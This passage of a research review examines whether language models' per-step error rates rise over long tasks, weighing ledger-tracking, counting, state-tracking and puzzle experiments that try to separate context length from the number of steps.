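Serval used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its thinking turned off. The model received the rules of a ledger once, then one record per message. Each record had a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with a running count of the records, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had already appeared in the run, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stayed in its history.

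The hazard differed greatly between parts of the reply when each was scored separately. Over 20 runs, the hazard of misjudging whether a code was a duplicate rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that. Another 20 runs on a second computer gave almost the same figures. The count was right in all 16,000 replies. The hazard of getting the code or the sum wrong stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data don't rule out a doubling late in the run.

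The model produced all these parts from the same context, which must have grown to roughly 23,000 tokens by the last step. If length made a model worse at everything, the count and the sums should have become less accurate too. The count depends only on the previous reply and the sum only on the current message, but the model must search its whole history to spot a duplicate.

### Where the late errors came from

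Some late duplicates were also harder to spot than any early ones. Serval made codes reappear 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after their first appearance, so duplicates with a 300-step gap couldn't occur before step 300. Gaps of 5 and 40 steps occurred in both halves of the run and can be compared fairly. The model missed 7 of 120 of these duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, which shows no sign of a decline in accuracy.

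In the second half, the model missed 20 of 80 duplicates at a distance of 150 steps and 8 of 80 at 300. The lost-in-the-middle effect may explain why it did better at 300 steps, since those codes first appeared near the start of the context, while many of the others were nearer the middle. However, the numbers are small.

The other source of late errors was false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate. It did this once in 3,860 new codes in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. The question was the same at every step, but the model had more and more codes to compare. It had seen about 100 earlier records on average in the first half and 300 in the second. If every earlier code carried the same small chance of a false match, false alarms should have tripled, so 39 late ones would imply about 13 early ones instead of one. (Some of the 39 came from runs that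 already contained a false alarm, and one may have encouraged the next.)

Serval suggests that the stored codes interfere with each other. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes related experiments by Wang and Sun, in which models had to keep track of values that changed repeatedly. Accuracy fell as the number of changes grew, and also when the text contained more values to track but stayed the same length. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two values but was right less than 5% of the time with 46. The amount of similar material in the context can therefore affect accuracy independently of the context's length.

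Earlier mistakes don't seem to explain the rising hazard in Serval. When Serval counted only steps in runs with no earlier error of any kind, the hazard for duplicates still rose, from 0.11% to 1.3% on the first computer and from 0.08% to 1.2% on the second. This is close to a direct observation of a rising hazard in clean runs. But the result depends on five late errors per computer, Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the late steps still included the long-distance duplicates.

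Whether this counts as a rising hazard depends on what "equal difficulty" means. Checking a code against 300 others is harder than checking it against ten, but there are more codes to check against only because the run has gone on. An agent that must remember which pages it has visited faces the same problem. The hazard rises if difficulty refers only to the new record, but Serval's data show no clear rise if difficulty also includes the history the model must search.

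Larger models had a much lower hazard for duplicates. After step 173, it was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.05% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### A counter that breaks without a long context

The count had been perfect, but it went wrong in all 20 runs on each computer when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before every record. Once the count was wrong, it was rarely right again, and 63% of all replies on the second computer had the wrong count. The block had no clear effect on the codes and sums.

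Context length can't explain these failures. Serval kept each block out of the history, so at step 100 the context was only 14% longer than in an undisturbed run (6,668 tokens instead of 5,861). The first counting error came at a median of step 114, while undisturbed runs kept a perfect count to step 400 in a context more than three times as long. The block did, however, change the text between the model's last count and the next record.

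The model also lost count when the added text was useful. When Serval listed the codes seen so far before each record, the model made about three quarters fewer mistakes about duplicates than in undisturbed runs, but it lost count at a median of step 18. When the rules were repeated before every record, the model misjudged a duplicate within the first 25 steps in all eight runs and lost count in six. Reminders helped in some of the experiments on goals and instructions, but this result suggests that a long reminder at every step can do harm.

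To find out what the count depended on, Serval returned to runs without inserted text and secretly raised one of the model's past counts by ten, shortly after step 100. In all 20 runs the model continued from the false number, and its count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule compares each answer with the model's own previous one, so it would not treat any of those later counts as a new mistake, and this test doesn't show that the planted error made the model more error-prone. When Serval stated the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

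In the last experiment, the irrelevant block was back in place for 200 steps, and Serval compared several kinds of added text.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Block and the correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Block, and the correct count once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

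The neutral text was as long as the reminder but didn't help, so the reminder must have worked because of its content. A single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four recovered for good, four relapsed, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to tell. The experimenter's program supplied the correct count, so an agent could use this remedy only if a reliable source outside the model kept the count.

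### Step count against length

Mittal argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that agents fail on longer tasks because of the number of steps, and that context length is not the cause. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them from 2024. In three of its tasks, the models had to track the balances of several accounts, follow one variable through a list of assignments, or apply a series of edits to a short string. Mittal gave them between 2 and 32 operations in three ways:

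- with the full history, where each operation came in its own message and everything stayed in the context;
- with a shortened history, where the messages were the same but only recent turns and some carried-over state remained;
- in a single message that contained all the operations. (Mittal calls this condition "padded", but it adds no filler.)

Models did best with the full history at every length. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history, 0.50 with the shortened one and 0.67 with a single message. Mittal reasons that if length caused the decline, shortening the history should have slowed it, but the decline became steeper.

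That conclusion doesn't follow, because no condition lengthened the context while keeping the number of operations the same. Shortening the history also removed text that the models may have needed, and this loss could outweigh any benefit of a shorter context. The single message removed the turns but contained the same operations. Even the full history of 32 short operations probably came to a few thousand tokens at most, whereas Du and colleagues added up to 30,000 tokens of filler when they measured the effect of length.

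The single-message results suggest that the number of operations matters more than the number of turns, at least in these tasks. Results from other experiments are mixed. Sinha and colleagues fixed the total number of words in the running-sum task and varied how many the model received per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns. Gemma3 12B did best with very simple or very complex turns and badly with those in between. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), models extended a program over three turns. They did much better when the researchers merged the three requests into one long prompt, and adding long but irrelevant earlier turns didn't account for the difference. But in the three-turn version, a model had to build on its own earlier code, which could contain mistakes.

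Agents may fail more often on longer tasks because the error rate per step rises, or only because more steps give them more chances to fail. Mittal found that a constant error rate per step, which would fit the second explanation, described the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

Yet Mittal also claims that the hazard rises, citing the fall in accuracy per step described in the first section. Mistakes made after a run's first mistake could account for much of that fall. In the data that Rahman and colleagues used, 1,122 runs that went wrong contained 6,967 mistakes, so 84% of mistakes came after an earlier one in the same run.

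### The hazard implied by success at different lengths

Mittal's fourth task shows the hazard more clearly. An agent had to follow a hidden chain for a set number of links, using a tool to inspect each node and find the next one. Every link requires the same kind of action, so a 16-link task begins much like an 8-link one. The assumption that a long task is a short one continued is therefore more plausible here than for METR's tasks.

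If a share $S_a$ of runs succeed at length $a$ and a share $S_b$ at the greater length $b$, the implied average hazard per step between the two lengths is

$$h = 1-\left(\frac{S_b}{S_a}\right)^{1/(b-a)}.$$

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links and 13% with 16, which implies a hazard of about 21% per step between those lengths. The table gives the same calculation for four models.

| Model | Steps 3–4 | Steps 5–8 | Steps 9–16 |
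|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 33% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 8% | no run succeeded |

The hazard rises sharply for Qwen2.5-72B, seems to level off for DeepSeek-V3 and falls for GPT-4o-mini. But Mittal's success rates in this task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each model and length. GPT-4o-mini's last hazard estimate depends on one success in 15, and a second success would have lowered it from about 12% to 5%. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% at 4 links to 33% at 16, which is impossible if a longer task is just a shorter one with more steps.

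The rise for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be chance. If its hazard had stayed at 3% after step 8, it would have succeeded in about two thirds of the 16-link runs instead of 13%. DeepSeek-V3's hazard wasn't constant either. If it had been 10% per step from the start, about a third of its 4-link runs would have failed, but none did.

For these two models, total risk grew faster than the number of links. This may be partly because an agent must know when to stop, and losing count is easier over 16 links than over 4. Mittal also reports that replies the harness couldn't parse became more common in longer tasks. If agents handled 16-link tasks less carefully from the first link, the figures could look the same even if the risk per link didn't rise during a run.

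The table is a safer guide than Mittal's projections for real tasks. The projections use an average success rate of 61% per step to predict 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100, but a constant 61% per step would give only about 2% success over 8 steps.

### Why a shorter history helped one task and hurt others

Sinha and colleagues also tried shortening the history in the running-sum task. They gave Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, and its accuracy improved as they reduced the number of turns. This works because the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the next word, so older turns add only length and past mistakes. The experiment can't show which of the two lowered accuracy, because dropping the older turns removed both. The tests with healed histories separate them better.

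In Mittal's account-balance task, a balance needed at step 30 may have last changed at step 3. Mittal carried some state forward when shortening the history, but suggests that the models did worse without the record of their own earlier reasoning. If lost information explains the damage, shortening the history should do little harm in the string-editing task, which needs only the current string. Mittal reports the slopes only for all three tasks together, but has published the raw runs, so other researchers could check each task separately.

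An experiment by Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, supports this explanation. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, calculate an MD5 checksum through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next without error. It got the right result in 21 of the 34 runs it finished. The success rate collapsed when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, although this made the context shorter. Moving the same reasoning into the model's visible replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The model apparently relied on finding its earlier reasoning where it had appeared during training.

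Shortening the history therefore tests the effect of length fairly only if the shorter version keeps everything the model needs for the next step, in a form it can use. The same condition applies to experiments on context management in search and coding agents.

### Repetitive work within a single reply

Models can also become unreliable over a few hundred simple operations within a single reply, without tools. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked five models to repeat a small operation many times. In the simplest task, the model had to replace every letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet. In others, it had to add two long numbers or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics using a short table. A reply counted as correct only if every position was right.

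With a constant error rate, the share of correct replies would shrink by the same factor for each added letter or digit. Hou and colleagues tested this on 19 combinations of model and task and rejected it for all of them. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped faster than a constant rate allows. They describe the drop with

$$S(N) = e^{-\beta_0 N\alpha^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the length, $\beta_0$ is a base error rate and $\alpha$ is a factor by which the error rate per position grows with each unit of length. If $\alpha = 1$, the rate is constant. Suppose a model gets half of all 20-letter strings right. With a constant rate, it would get 71% of 10-letter strings and 25% of 40-letter strings right. With $\alpha = 1.05$, which is within the range of the fitted values, the figures would be 81% and 2.5%.

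Other formulas fitted about as well, and the Weibull curve fitted best for 14 of the 19 combinations, with a shape that would mean a rising hazard. But the data are again success rates for tasks of different lengths. In the researchers' own formula, the error rate depends on the length of the whole string, so a model would be more likely to get the first letter wrong in a long string than in a short one. A hazard that rises from letter to letter could produce the same curve.

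Hou and colleagues have published their raw records, which should make it possible to separate the effect of length from that of step count. In the letter task, every position needs the same operation and none depends on the others. Among strings of the same length, the positions of the first wrong letters would give the hazard at each step directly.

The results also count against length in tokens as the main cause. The length at which half the replies were correct ranged from 7 letters for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 167 letters for GPT-5, all tiny compared with an agent's context. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 21 letters when the alphabet had 13 letters, but only 12 when it had four. A smaller alphabet means more repetition, so similar items may compete for attention, as in Serval's false alarms. (The way models break strings into tokens could also be responsible.)

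Splitting the work into parts helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the symbol task, it reached its 50% point at about 80 symbols in one reply, 136 when the researchers divided the string between two separate prompts, and 155 with three. The total number of operations stayed the same, so splitting should have made no difference if the error rate per operation were constant. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less or nothing, depending on the scoring, partly because it made mistakes when recombining the parts.

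Success falls more gradually on some tasks. In *seqBench* (2025), it fell roughly exponentially with the number of reasoning steps a problem needed, as expected if the hazard were constant. The number of steps over which success fell to 37% ranged from 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But if problems of the same length differed in difficulty, those differences could have hidden a rising hazard, as they can in METR's data.

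### Many steps without a growing history

More steps can raise the hazard only through what they leave behind in the context, the agent's files or other systems. Wang and colleagues similarly write the hazard of an individual run as a function of the task, the run's history so far and any safeguards, so the step number is at most a stand-in for these.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a very long task without accumulating a history. The task was Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate model call, chose between several answers by vote, and made no errors. To have an even chance of getting that far, a system needs a hazard below one in 1.5 million per step. Voting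 accounts for part of this reliability, but the system showed no decline over a million steps.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that the hazard can still vary between steps when the model starts fresh at each one. Models were given the strategy for each puzzle and shown only the current position. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. In a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, it was almost perfect at most steps but wrong more than half the time at a few. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble in larger versions. Voting didn't help at those steps, because the model kept making the same mistake.

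In these tests the context was equally short at every step and contained no earlier moves, so neither length nor past mistakes can explain the difficult steps. If such steps happened to come late in a run, they would look like a gradual decline. Pai and Xian may have seen something similar. In seven of their longer runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64-round calculation, which suggests a problem at a fixed point in the calculation rather than a gradual decline.

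Pushkin and Abbé also ran a test that comes close to holding difficulty constant. They had models predict eight moves at a time from nearly every position in the checkers puzzle, so most moves appeared at every place in the sequence and hard moves couldn't be concentrated at the end. The accuracy of o4-mini typically fell as it got further from its starting position. GPT-5.2 stayed highly accurate throughout if its first move was right, and starting on an easy move sometimes helped it solve a hard one that it got wrong when it started on the hard one. A correct history can evidently make an error on the next step less likely, at least for some models. But some of the later moves came after a mistake, so the accuracy figures don't measure the hazard alone, and eight moves are few compared with an agent's run.
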